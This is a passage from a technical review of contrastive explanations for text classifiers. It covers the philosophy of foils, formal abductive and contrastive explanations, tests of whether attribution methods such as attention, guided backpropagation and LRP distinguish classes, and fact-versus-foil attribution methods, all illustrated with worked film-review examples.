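The main difference is in "drags", which cancels about three quarters of the effect of "superb" when the foil is negative but less than half when the foil is neutral. Someone who asks why the review isn't negative should learn that "drags" nearly made it negative.

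Changing the foil can also make a word irrelevant. Suppose the model gave "unforgettable" a weight of 1.0 for positive, 1.0 for negative and zero for neutral, because people use the word in both rave reviews and hostile ones. The word would help explain why a review is positive rather than neutral, but not why it is positive rather than negative. The ordinary attribution for the positive class gives the word a score of 1.0 for both foils.

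Subtracting scores word by word is closer to Lewis's rule than to Lipton's. It picks out "superb" because the word favours positive and would not have favoured negative, regardless of whether another word similarly favours negative, as "drags" does with a weight of 1.5. The total is only 0.2 because the two sides nearly balance, so a contrastive attribution should include the words that favour the foil as well as those that favour the fact.

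### Whether every why-question has a foil

AI researchers know these ideas mainly through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first major finding is that people explain why one event occurred instead of another, even when the question doesn't mention the other event. Miller later formalized contrastive explanation using structural causal models.

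One argument for this view is that people usually ask why when something surprises them, and the event they expected is the foil. Another is that a question without a foil can be ambiguous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good answer if the alternative was not drinking, but a bad one if the alternative was tea. There is also some experimental support. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, cite a study in which people explaining why an item belonged to one category implicitly referred to another.

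Contrastive questions are often easier to answer, too. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. A complete explanation would also have to include the eyes, wings and stinger.

Contrastive explanations can also be more useful for finding faults. If a car is belching black smoke, a full list of causes will include many that the engine needs to run at all. Lipton argues that someone who wants to repair the car is better off asking why it is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a developer investigating a misclassified review needs the words that favoured the wrong class over the right one, and has less use for words that raised the scores of both classes.

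Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber recognise "plain fact" questions, which people ask out of curiosity about how something came about. They distinguish these from three kinds of contrast, all of which can arise with a classifier:

- Why does this text belong to one class rather than another?
- Why does this text belong to one class while that text belongs to another?
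- Why did this text belong to one class last month and another class today, after a model update?

Word-score subtraction answers only the first, because the others involve a second text or a second model.

A more basic objection is that "Why P rather than Q?" may just mean "Why P and not Q?" If so, we could explain P in the ordinary way and add that P ruled out Q, and contrastive explanation would need no theory of its own. The objection looks especially strong for classifiers, which usually assign exactly one class to each text, so once we have explained why the model chose positive, it follows that it did not choose negative.

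Lipton replies first that some facts and foils don't exclude each other. Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, so nothing about Smith's illness prevented Jones's. His second reply is that the foil matters even when the two do exclude each other. If Johnson won a race held at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly there, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. On the "P and not Q" view, whatever explained Johnson's victory would explain equally well why he beat each rival. "Unforgettable" is the same kind of case for a classifier.

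Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. Lipton's taste for modern plays may explain why he saw a modern play rather than an old one, but not why he went out that evening. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's analysis can account for this by reading the question as "Why P, given that either P or Q happened?"

This reading fits a softmax classifier exactly. The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

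$$\frac{p_P}{p_Q} = e^{s_P - s_Q}$$

This is why a lead of 0.2 over negative gave positive a 55% probability when those were the only two classes. With only positive and neutral, the lead of 0.6 gives 65%. Neither calculation uses the third class's score. So the subtraction in the table answers exactly Hitchcock's version of the question, and a contrastive explanation can be seen as one part of a fuller explanation. Whether we call the part or the whole "the explanation" is mostly a matter of terminology.

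### Who chooses the foil

Someone must choose a foil before an explainer can subtract the foil's scores. Using "not P" as the default has two problems. Miller, following Lipton, warns that answering "Why P rather than not P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. This default can also change the question. The example model predicts positive with a probability of only 42%, so it rates "not positive" as more likely. Positive is more likely than each other class but not than all of them combined, so an explanation can only address its lead over individual classes.

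Lipton gives a deeper reason for naming a foil. To explain why Johnson won, we have to consider what would have been different beforehand if he had lost, but he could have lost in too many ways. Specifying a loss to Christie narrows them down. Similarly, a review could have failed to be positive by containing a complaint, by only summarizing the plot, or in many other ways.

Software could automatically use the class with the second-highest score (negative in the example) as the foil, but the user may have had a different class in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the user's reasoning, so that the explanation corrects the user's mistake. If the user thought the review was neutral, a comparison with the negative class gives too much weight to "drags".

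A user's foil may not even be one of the classifier's classes. In Miller's imagined conversation, someone asks why the program didn't label the eight-legged creature an octopus. The program has no score for "octopus" and can only reply that it classifies arthropods.

People are fairly good at guessing an unstated foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave about 200 people 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window even though only Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three foils the questioner meant: Frank opening it, Sally leaving it closed, or Sally turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged the same alternatives in different ways.

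The foils people chose correlated at 0.82 with other people's judgements of what could have happened instead. The correlation was only 0.58 with predictions people made before learning the outcome, and 0.62 with judgements of which alternative was closest to the outcome. For a classifier, this suggests the best guess at a reader's foil is the class the reader would have found reasonable after seeing both the text and the prediction.

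Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. Guessing among three options would match about five. Newer models may do better, but the recommendation to state the foil explicitly is still sensible because it takes the user only a few words.

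### The definition in formal logic

Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers have a stricter definition, in which an explanation is a set of features instead of a list of scores. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, set it out for a classifier $\kappa$ that assigns class $c$ to an input $v$. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features $X$ that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

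$$\forall x:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features $Y$ whose change can alter the prediction while everything else stays the same:

$$\exists x:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) describes an abductive explanation as locking enough features to make the outcome unavoidable, and a contrastive explanation as unlocking enough to make the opposite outcome possible.

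For example, a spam filter might mark an email as spam if the email contains "prize" and at least one of "click" and "urgent". It would mark an email that contains all three words as spam, and that email can be changed only by deleting words.

Locking "prize" together with either "click" or "urgent" guarantees the spam label. No single word is enough, and neither is "click" with "urgent", because "prize" could still be deleted. The abductive explanations are therefore {prize, click} and {prize, urgent}. Deleting "prize" alone changes the label. Deleting both "click" and "urgent" also changes it, but deleting only one of them does not. The contrastive explanations are therefore {prize} and {click, urgent}. Both are minimal because no word can be left out of either, even though one is larger.

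Either list can be computed from the other. A set "hits" a list of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. To hit both {prize} and {click, urgent}, a set must contain "prize" and either "click" or "urgent", which gives the abductive explanations {prize, click} and {prize, urgent}. Conversely, the contrastive explanations {prize} and {click, urgent} each hit both abductive explanations.

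This works because a set of words that guarantees the prediction when held fixed must include at least one word from every set that could change the prediction. If it missed one of those sets completely, all of that set's words would be free to change and the label could flip. Conversely, if it includes a word from each of them, the words left free can't change the label. Fionda and colleagues credit this result, called hitting-set duality, to work by Ignatiev and others in 2020. A program that finds all the explanations of one kind can use it to derive all those of the other.

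Cuartas Granada and colleagues turn the sets into scores by defining a feature's attribution as the fraction of abductive explanations that contain it. In the spam example, "prize" scores 1 and the other two words score 0.5 each.

Despite its name, a contrastive explanation in this sense has no particular foil. The formula requires only that the new class differ from $c$, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues treat all other outcomes alike. With two classes this makes no difference, since only one foil is possible. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* similarly notes that counterfactual explanations, which researchers often confuse with contrastive ones, differ from them clearly when there are several classes but less clearly when there are two.

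The film review shows how much the two can differ. Deleting "superb" makes the model predict negative, so {superb} is a contrastive explanation in the formal sense. But no deletion makes it predict neutral, since even deleting all three weighted words only produces a three-way tie at zero. If we replace the condition $\kappa(x) \neq c$ with "$\kappa(x)$ is neutral" and allow only deletions, no explanation exists. The scores still explain why the review is positive rather than neutral.

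### What two cases share and where they differ

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, bring the foil back into the logical definition. In their framework, an explanation has three parts: what is true of the first case, what is true of the second, and what is true of both. The first and third parts together must guarantee the fact, and the second and third must guarantee the foil. The three parts must be as short as possible in total, and among equally short explanations, the one with the longest shared part is preferred.

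Suppose one email contains "prize" and "click" and goes to spam, while another contains only "prize" and doesn't. The shared part is that both contain "prize" and neither contains "urgent". The absence of "urgent" is included because that word would have sent the second email to spam too. The difference is that only the first contains "click". This follows Lipton's rule closely, since "click" has no counterpart in the second email.

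When there is only one case, the framework has to construct a second, which it can do in two ways. Geibinger and colleagues imagine a large white bird with webbed feet, a pouch under its beak and no grey wing. One rule classifies any bird with a pouch as a pelican. Another classifies a bird as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet.

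The smallest change that would make the bird a seagull is to make it small and remove its pouch. Choosing the shortest pair of reasons instead also gives it a grey wing. That change is unnecessary, but it is included because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet". The first answer is better for someone who wants to know what would have altered a decision, but the second compares the two rules more concisely.

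The framework requires a classifier written as logical formulas, and Geibinger and colleagues prove that several versions of the problem belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The framework is therefore more practical for small rule-based models than for neural text classifiers, whose explainers generally produce approximate scores or edits.

### Two requirements under one name

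Researchers may call explanations of a text classifier contrastive in either of two senses. In the first, class discrimination, explanations of the same text for different target classes must differ. In the second, a single explanation must address a stated foil, the alternative class with which the prediction is contrasted. An explainer can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

The exact attributions for positive, negative and neutral in the film review all differ, so they discriminate between the classes, but none of them compares two classes. A user who saw only the positive attribution for a review containing "unforgettable" could easily take the word as a reason why the review isn't negative. If the user also had the negative attribution, they could subtract one from the other, provided that the scores were on the same scale and both lists covered the same words. Miller criticizes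 much of the earlier work in AI for answering contrastive questions with two complete explanations and leaving people to find the difference.

Suppose an explainer names the one word that most changes the gap between the scores of the fact and the foil, in either direction. To explain why the review is positive rather than negative, it returns "superb", which raises positive's score relative to negative's by 3.0. With negative as the target class and positive as the foil, it returns "superb" again, because the word lowers negative's score relative to positive's by the same amount. Both answers correctly address the stated foil, but they are identical, so the explainer would fail a test of class discrimination.

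## Testing whether explanations differ between classes

Class discrimination is in some ways easier to test than consistency. A tester explains one text twice, with a different target class each time, and measures how much the two attributions overlap. Both attributions cover the same words, so the tester doesn't have to align them or judge whether two texts are similar enough that their explanations should be similar.

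Dembinsky and colleagues call this test output contrastivity and describe three ways of choosing the classes. Some researchers compare the most likely class with the least likely one, some compare the top class with a random one, and those working on a binary task compare the only two classes. Measures for comparing the explanations include the L0 distance (the number of scores that differ), the L2 or straight-line distance, rank correlation and, for images, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, replaces SSIM with Pearson correlation, which shows more directly whether two explanations point in similar directions. Correlation also suits text better, since SSIM compares patches of neighbouring pixels.

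Nauta and colleagues describe a related property, target discriminativeness, which is how useful an explanation is for predicting the class. One way to measure it is to remove the explanation from the input and test how well the class can still be predicted from the rest.

### What happens when the signs go

The result depends heavily on how the tester handles negative scores. The table compares the exact attributions from the worked example. The last column uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical lists and grows as the lists become more different.

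| Target classes | Cosine, signed | Cosine, negatives set to zero | Cosine, absolute values | KL divergence, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | −0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Positive and neutral | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

"Superb" counts for positive and against negative, while "but" and "drags" do the opposite. Every word therefore has opposite signs in the two attributions, and removing the signs turns −0.82 into +0.82. It also reverses the order of the rows, because the explanation for negative differs more from the explanation for positive than the explanation for neutral does only when the signs are kept.

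The result also depends on which classes are compared. Comparing the most likely class (positive) with the least likely (neutral) gives a signed cosine of 0.15. A tester who picks the second class at random would get −0.82 half the time.

*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* uses the KL divergence to measure contrastivity in language models:

$$KL(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

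$P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the importance of word $i$ for the two classes, and a higher divergence counts as more contrastive. The formula needs non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so a tester has to convert signed scores first. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives (0.67, 0.07, 0.27) for positive and (0.36, 0.11, 0.54) for negative, with a divergence of 0.20. Under the paper's definition, positive scores should also go with the target class and negative scores with the opposite class, but the conversion removes the signs, so the divergence doesn't reflect whether they do. The divergence also becomes infinite if any word has a score of zero for the second class but not for the first, unless the software adds a small constant.

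An unsigned score may mean little, because random explanations can also look contrastive. Suppose an explainer gives each word a random number between 0 and 1 and draws new numbers for each class. In a long text, the two lists would have a KL divergence of about 0.5 and a cosine of about 0.75. By both measures, they would look more contrastive than the exact attributions for positive and negative. Randomised explainers such as LIME have a milder form of this problem, so testers should also report how much two explanations for the same class differ.

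### Two classes whose probabilities sum to one

Binary sentiment is a particularly poor setting for the test. In a two-class model the probabilities always sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

$$p_{\text{pos}}(x) + p_{\text{neg}}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial p_{\text{pos}}}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial x_i}$$

The two gradients are exact opposites. If an explainer takes their absolute values or their L2 norm, it returns the same list for both classes, so for any network and any text the cosine is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.

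If the explainer keeps the signs, the cosine is always −1, which is no more informative. The same holds for input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion when they explain probabilities with the same settings for both classes. LIME also gives exact opposites if it uses the same random deletions for both classes. Even random scores would get a perfect −1 if the explainer flipped their signs for the second class.

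Explaining the class scores instead of the probabilities removes this constraint but creates another problem. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every class's score leaves them unchanged. Suppose we raise the weight of "superb" by 3.0 for both classes. The attributions become (5.0, −0.2, −0.8) and (2.0, 0.3, 1.5), and their cosine rises from −0.82 to 0.68, even though the model's probabilities stay the same for every text. Removing everything the two classes share would instead give a cosine of −1.

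Explaining a class's probability automatically removes the part of the explanation that all classes share. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which re-examined a method for image classifiers, notes that explaining a softmax probability, unlike explaining a raw score, gives a weighted contrast between classes.

On binary sentiment, then, a contrastivity score for probabilities mainly shows whether the explainer keeps signs. A score for raw outputs also depends on weights that don't affect the predictions. Either score can reveal that an explainer ignores the target class, as long as the explainer's word scores would otherwise have signs, but neither shows that the right words got the high scores. A task with three or more classes is a better test because the probability gradients for any two classes don't have to be exact opposites, although the gradients for all the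 classes still sum to zero.

### Explainers that take no target class

Attention weights fail the test by construction. In the networks that Jain and Wallace studied, an encoder turns the words into vectors $h_t$, and the attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$. The network then adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to the output layer:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

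The classes enter only through $\theta$, after the network has computed the weights. Each text therefore has the same list of weights for every class, so the cosine similarity between the explanations for any two classes is 1.

Jain and Wallace's experiments could not have revealed this problem. Jain and Wallace correlated attention with the absolute value of the gradient, and all seven of their text classification tasks were binary. By the identity above, the two probabilities have the same absolute gradients, so each correlation would be the same for either class. For their second measure, they removed one word at a time and added up the sizes of the changes in all the outputs, which also leaves out the direction. On the IMDB reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler one. Even a correlation of 1 would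 not have shown which class a word supported, because the absolute gradient measures only how strongly the word affects the output.

The replies also mostly ignored the target class. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of attention: a comparison with uniform weights, a measure of variation between training seeds, a diagnostic with frozen weights, and training a model to have misleading attention. None of them compares target classes. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want a faithful importance score for each word should use methods designed to produce one, such as gradients and LIME. Those methods also let the user choose a class.

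Transformers have many attention layers, and combining them doesn't help. A common method, attention rollout, averages the attention maps within each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for connections that bypass the layer, and multiplies the results together:

$$\text{rollout} = \prod_{b=1}^{B}\big(I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}\big)$$

Here $A^{(b)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $b$, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over its parallel attention maps, or heads. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that a given input gets the same result whatever the target class. This follows from the formula, so it holds for text as well as images.

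To fix this, they replace the attention weights with relevance scores multiplied by the gradient of the target class, and keep only the positive values. *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes a similar change to another attention-based method for images. In the worked example, keeping only positive values, unlike taking absolute values, leaves "superb" for the positive class and "but" and "drags" for the negative class, so the two explanations share no words. However, the explanation for the positive class then omits "drags", even though that word nearly changed the prediction.

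Some recent work on image transformers still uses rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers it for one experiment because it stays close to how the network routes information. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes it as informative for photographs of a single labelled object. But a mixed film review, like a photograph of a cat and a dog, contains evidence for more than one class. Attention might correctly give large weights to both "superb" and "drags", but readers could tell which class each word supported only if they already knew what the words meant.

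### Explainers that barely respond to the class

Other explainers take a target class as input but return nearly the same result for every class. The main evidence comes from images. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied guided backpropagation and the older, related method DeconvNet. Both produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient.

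Guided backpropagation gives similar explanations for different classes because, unlike ordinary backpropagation, it discards negative gradients at each ReLU. A negative gradient marks a unit that counts against the target class. Without these gradients, the explanation is a sum of image patterns with non-negative weights, and the class affects only those weights. Nie and colleagues prove that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, this sum approximately reproduces the input image for every class. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, the patterns for different units in a late layer are almost identical, so any weighted average of them looks the same.

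Nie and colleagues confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each photograph. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a lot but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

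Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in several versions of LRP and related methods that pass down only positive contributions. At each layer, such a rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any starting vector $v$,

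$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The starting vector encodes the target class, but it now affects only the size of the result, not its direction. Explanation software usually rescales the map, which removes the remaining effect of the target class.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Relevance starts at (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer, the vectors are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.92. After three layers, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), with a cosine of 0.9999. If each unit instead passed on 120% and −20%, the total relevance would stay the same, but the difference between the classes would grow with each layer. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues stress the importance of negative relevance scores.

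Sixt and colleagues explained the correct class and a random class for 200 ImageNet images. The methods that converge in this way gave maps for the two classes with an SSIM very close to 1. For the rest, including gradient methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. The basic LRP rule passed too, but it keeps negative contributions and is equivalent to input-times-gradient in ReLU networks, so Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method. Knowing that an explainer uses LRP is therefore not enough to tell whether it can distinguish classes.

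Chefer and colleagues are more critical of the gradient methods, saying that input-times-gradient and integrated gradients also give similar outputs in practice, whichever class one chooses. The two papers may disagree less than they seem, since an SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 means that the maps differ but are still clearly related.

Chefer and colleagues tested an image transformer by removing the patches that an explainer ranked highest and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area is better. They ran the test once with explanations for the predicted class and once with explanations for the correct class.

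| Explainer | Predicted class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive contributions only | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| LRP, last attention layer only | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| Grad-CAM (weights the last layer's features by the gradient) | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 16.04 |

The two LRP variants gave practically the same result for the predicted class and the correct class. The gaps for the other methods are small too, but a gap can only appear when the model makes a mistake, because otherwise the two classes are the same. Images with two objects give a more direct comparison. On these, only Grad-CAM and the new method produced clearly different maps for the two classes.

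There is less evidence for text. Chefer and colleagues' BERT experiment used film reviews with two classes and compared the highlighted words with those people had marked, which doesn't test whether explanations differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues knew of only one use of these methods on recurrent networks, and it used the basic LRP rule. Their theorem implies that positive-only rules would converge there as well, though they say the speed of convergence still needs to be measured for each type of network. A shallow text classifier may be less affected because there are fewer matrices to multiply. The clearest example for text of a method that ignores the class is layer activation, which came second in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test even though it doesn't use the model's output.

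Guided backpropagation could fail to tell classes apart on text, though this is a conjecture. If it reproduced a text network's input, as it does for images, it would return the word vectors. Taking the L2 norm would then score each word by the length of its vector, regardless of the class.

### What a failure means

Researchers disagree about whether such a failure matters for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues classify output contrastivity under plausibility alone. This is a little odd, because they count Honegger's separability axiom, which requires different inputs to get different explanations, as partly a matter of fidelity. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* likewise uses the random-class test only to check target specificity, not to measure faithfulness.

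Sixt and colleagues, on the other hand, argue that an explainer that ignores a network's last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully, because that layer is where the classes separate. They suggest that few people had noticed this failure because users can always blame the network for a strange explanation, and because standard image datasets contain only one type of object per picture. They also accept that the failure may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where simple local features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains little evidence against it.

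*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) gives Sixt and colleagues some support. It compared the random-class test with a test that randomises the network's parameters and checks whether the explanation changes. The two tests ranked image explainers similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.76 for two networks on ImageNet and 0.53 for one on a smaller dataset. Dembinsky and colleagues classify the parameter test under fidelity, so two tests that often agree are under different desiderata. But the correlation could arise just because the same few explainers fail both tests.

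*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that maps from modified backpropagation show the input information the network used and do not score the inputs. If so, a map could be the same for every class and still be accurate.

Much of the dispute is about what the explanation is supposed to show. If software labels a map "evidence for negative" but would show the same map for positive, the label misdescribes any model that weighs the words differently for the two classes. If the software instead labels that map "words the model used", the map may be accurate, but it can't explain why the model chose one class over another.

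### When two classes depend on the same words

An explainer can also score badly because it is accurate. In the earlier example, "unforgettable" has a weight of 1.0 for both the positive and negative classes. If no other word in a review has any weight for those classes, the exact attributions for the two are identical. A perfect explainer would then have a cosine similarity of 1 and a KL divergence of 0, the worst possible results.

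Overlap of this kind is probably common when classes are closely related. A classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic might treat "team" and "season" as evidence for both baseball and hockey. Comparing baseball with an unrelated topic would hide this overlap, so a test that compares the most likely class with the least likely could miss it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluated explanations of satellite and aerial images, warns that dependencies between labels can cause problems for the random-class test. *CASE* (2025) points out that a feature can have a positive gradient for several classes at once, so the gradient shows that the feature supports a class but not that it is specific to that class.

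One solution is to build cases in which the right amount of overlap is known. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) does this for images. Suppose that one feature, covering the pixels $A$, supports class $a$, and a separate feature, covering the pixels $B$, supports class $b$. The overlap is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A \cup B} \min(R_i^a,\, R_i^b)}{\sum_{i \in A} R_i^a + \sum_{i \in B} R_i^b}$$

where $R_i^a$ and $R_i^b$ are the attributions of pixel $i$ for the two classes. The result is 1 if the explainer ignores the class and 0 if the scores move entirely from one feature to the other. For "superb" and "drags", the exact attributions give 0 with negative scores set to zero, but 0.51 with absolute values. When one feature serves both classes, the paper instead measures the correlation between the two attributions, and a high value means that the explainer credits the same feature for both,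 as it should.

For ordinary texts, a tester can check whether the overlap between two classes' explanations is correct by deleting the shared words and measuring how the model's scores change. Deleting "unforgettable" lowers the positive and negative scores by the same amount, so the word should get the same attribution for both classes. The attributions for "superb" should differ, because deleting it moves the two scores in opposite directions.

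## Methods that explain one class against another

Even when separate attributions for the positive and negative classes correctly distinguish the two, the reader still has to compare the attributions. Some methods explain the contrast directly. They either score each word by its effect on the gap between the model's scores for the predicted class (the fact) and an alternative class (the foil), or rewrite the text until the model predicts the foil.

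### Scoring the gap between two classes

Almost any attribution method becomes contrastive if we use it to explain the fact's score minus the foil's score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this for three methods. Write $q(y_t \mid x)$ and $q(y_f \mid x)$ for the model's outputs for the fact and the foil, and $x_i$ for the vector of word $i$. The contrastive gradient is then

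$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Contrastive input-times-gradient uses this gradient in place of the ordinary one. The contrastive gradient norm sums the absolute values of this gradient's coordinates. Contrastive erasure applies occlusion to the difference between the two outputs.

For input-times-gradient and erasure, the result equals the fact's attribution minus the foil's. This doesn't hold for the gradient norm, because it drops the signs. In the bag-of-words example, the gradients for "superb" are 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative. Subtracting their sizes gives 1.0, but the word's real effect on the gap is 3.0, so the subtraction has to come before the norm. Even then, the norm can't show which of the two classes a word favours.

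Yin and Neubig designed these methods for language models that predict the next word, which are in effect classifiers with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. For example, given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary input-times-gradient usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it favours "crying" and "walking" just as much as "barking". If "from" adds 3.0 to the score of every such verb, and "dog" adds 1.5 to "barking" and nothing to "crying", the ordinary attribution ranks "from" first. The contrastive attribution for "barking" against "crying" gives "from" zero and "dog" 1.5.

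Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They wrote rules to find the word that settles the choice, here "Katherine". Across 12 types of pair and two language models, contrastive explanations generally matched this evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. Strictly, this tests plausibility, because the rules come from grammar and not from the model. However, "Katherine" is the only obvious source of the information a model needs to choose "herself" reliably.

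Contrastive explanations also made people significantly better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The task suited these explanations because they show why a model predicted one word rather than another.

### Keeping only what separates the fact from the foil

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work inside the network, just before its last layer. By that point the network has turned the text into a single vector $h$, and each class's score is the dot product of $h$ with that class's weight vector. The gap between the two scores is therefore the dot product of $h$ with $u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$. Any part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ adds equally to both scores, so they discard it by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

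$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h$$

This isolates the information that the last layer uses to choose between the two classes, but it doesn't show which features of the text supplied it. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues remove a feature and measure what changes. They remove words by masking them. To remove a concept such as gender, they train linear classifiers to detect it in $h$, and delete the directions that those classifiers use until no linear classifier can find the concept. If $p$ stands for the model's probabilities before the removal and $q$ for those afterwards, the measure is

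$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the feature favoured the fact. The table gives the values for the film review, with positive as the fact.

| Word removed | δ, foil negative | δ, foil neutral |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| but | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| drags | −0.37 | −0.17 |

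The projection does not change $\delta$, because $\delta$ depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the projection preserves. For a single word, $\delta$ is in effect contrastive erasure expressed as a change in probability.

A drawback of using probabilities is that they barely change near 0 and 1. Suppose a word adds 3.0 to the fact's lead. Removing it gives a $\delta$ of 0.61 if the lead is 2.0, but only 0.006 if the lead is 8.0. So when the model was far from choosing a foil, $\delta$ will be close to zero even for a word that greatly affects the lead.

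Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to a RoBERTa model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that such models rely on shortcuts. They tend to predict "implies" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first, and "contradicts" when the second sentence contains a negation. The contrastive measure shows which alternative each shortcut helps to rule out.

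| Feature | Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | implies | neither | 0.433 |
| Shared words | implies | contradicts | 0.006 |
| Negation | contradicts | implies | 0.195 |
| Negation | contradicts | neither | 0.051 |

The first result fits the data, where about 30% of the sentence pairs with complete word overlap are contradictions and only 7% are "neither". Overlap is therefore much better evidence against "neither" than against contradiction. The negation result is more direct, because two of the researchers rewrote sentences by hand to add a negation without changing the meaning, so any change in the prediction came from the wording alone.

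The second experiment used BIOS, a dataset of short biographies, and a model that predicts each person's profession from 27 options. Removing gender mattered most when the model predicted "paralegal" and the foil was "attorney", with a $\delta$ of 0.80. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The next largest value was 0.23, for "professor" against "teacher". The model appears to use gender mainly to separate professions whose biographies are otherwise alike.

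Masking people's names and pronouns, however, gave a $\delta$ of only about 0.11 for paralegal against attorney. Other words in the biographies may also reveal gender, which would account for some of the difference. But deleting a concept from $h$ can also remove other information. Because 91% of paralegals are women, some of the directions that predict gender probably also carry information about the job. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* reports a similar problem with other interventions on language models, including gender-based ones that unexpectedly changed unrelated completions. The figure of 0.80 may therefore overstate the model's reliance on gender.

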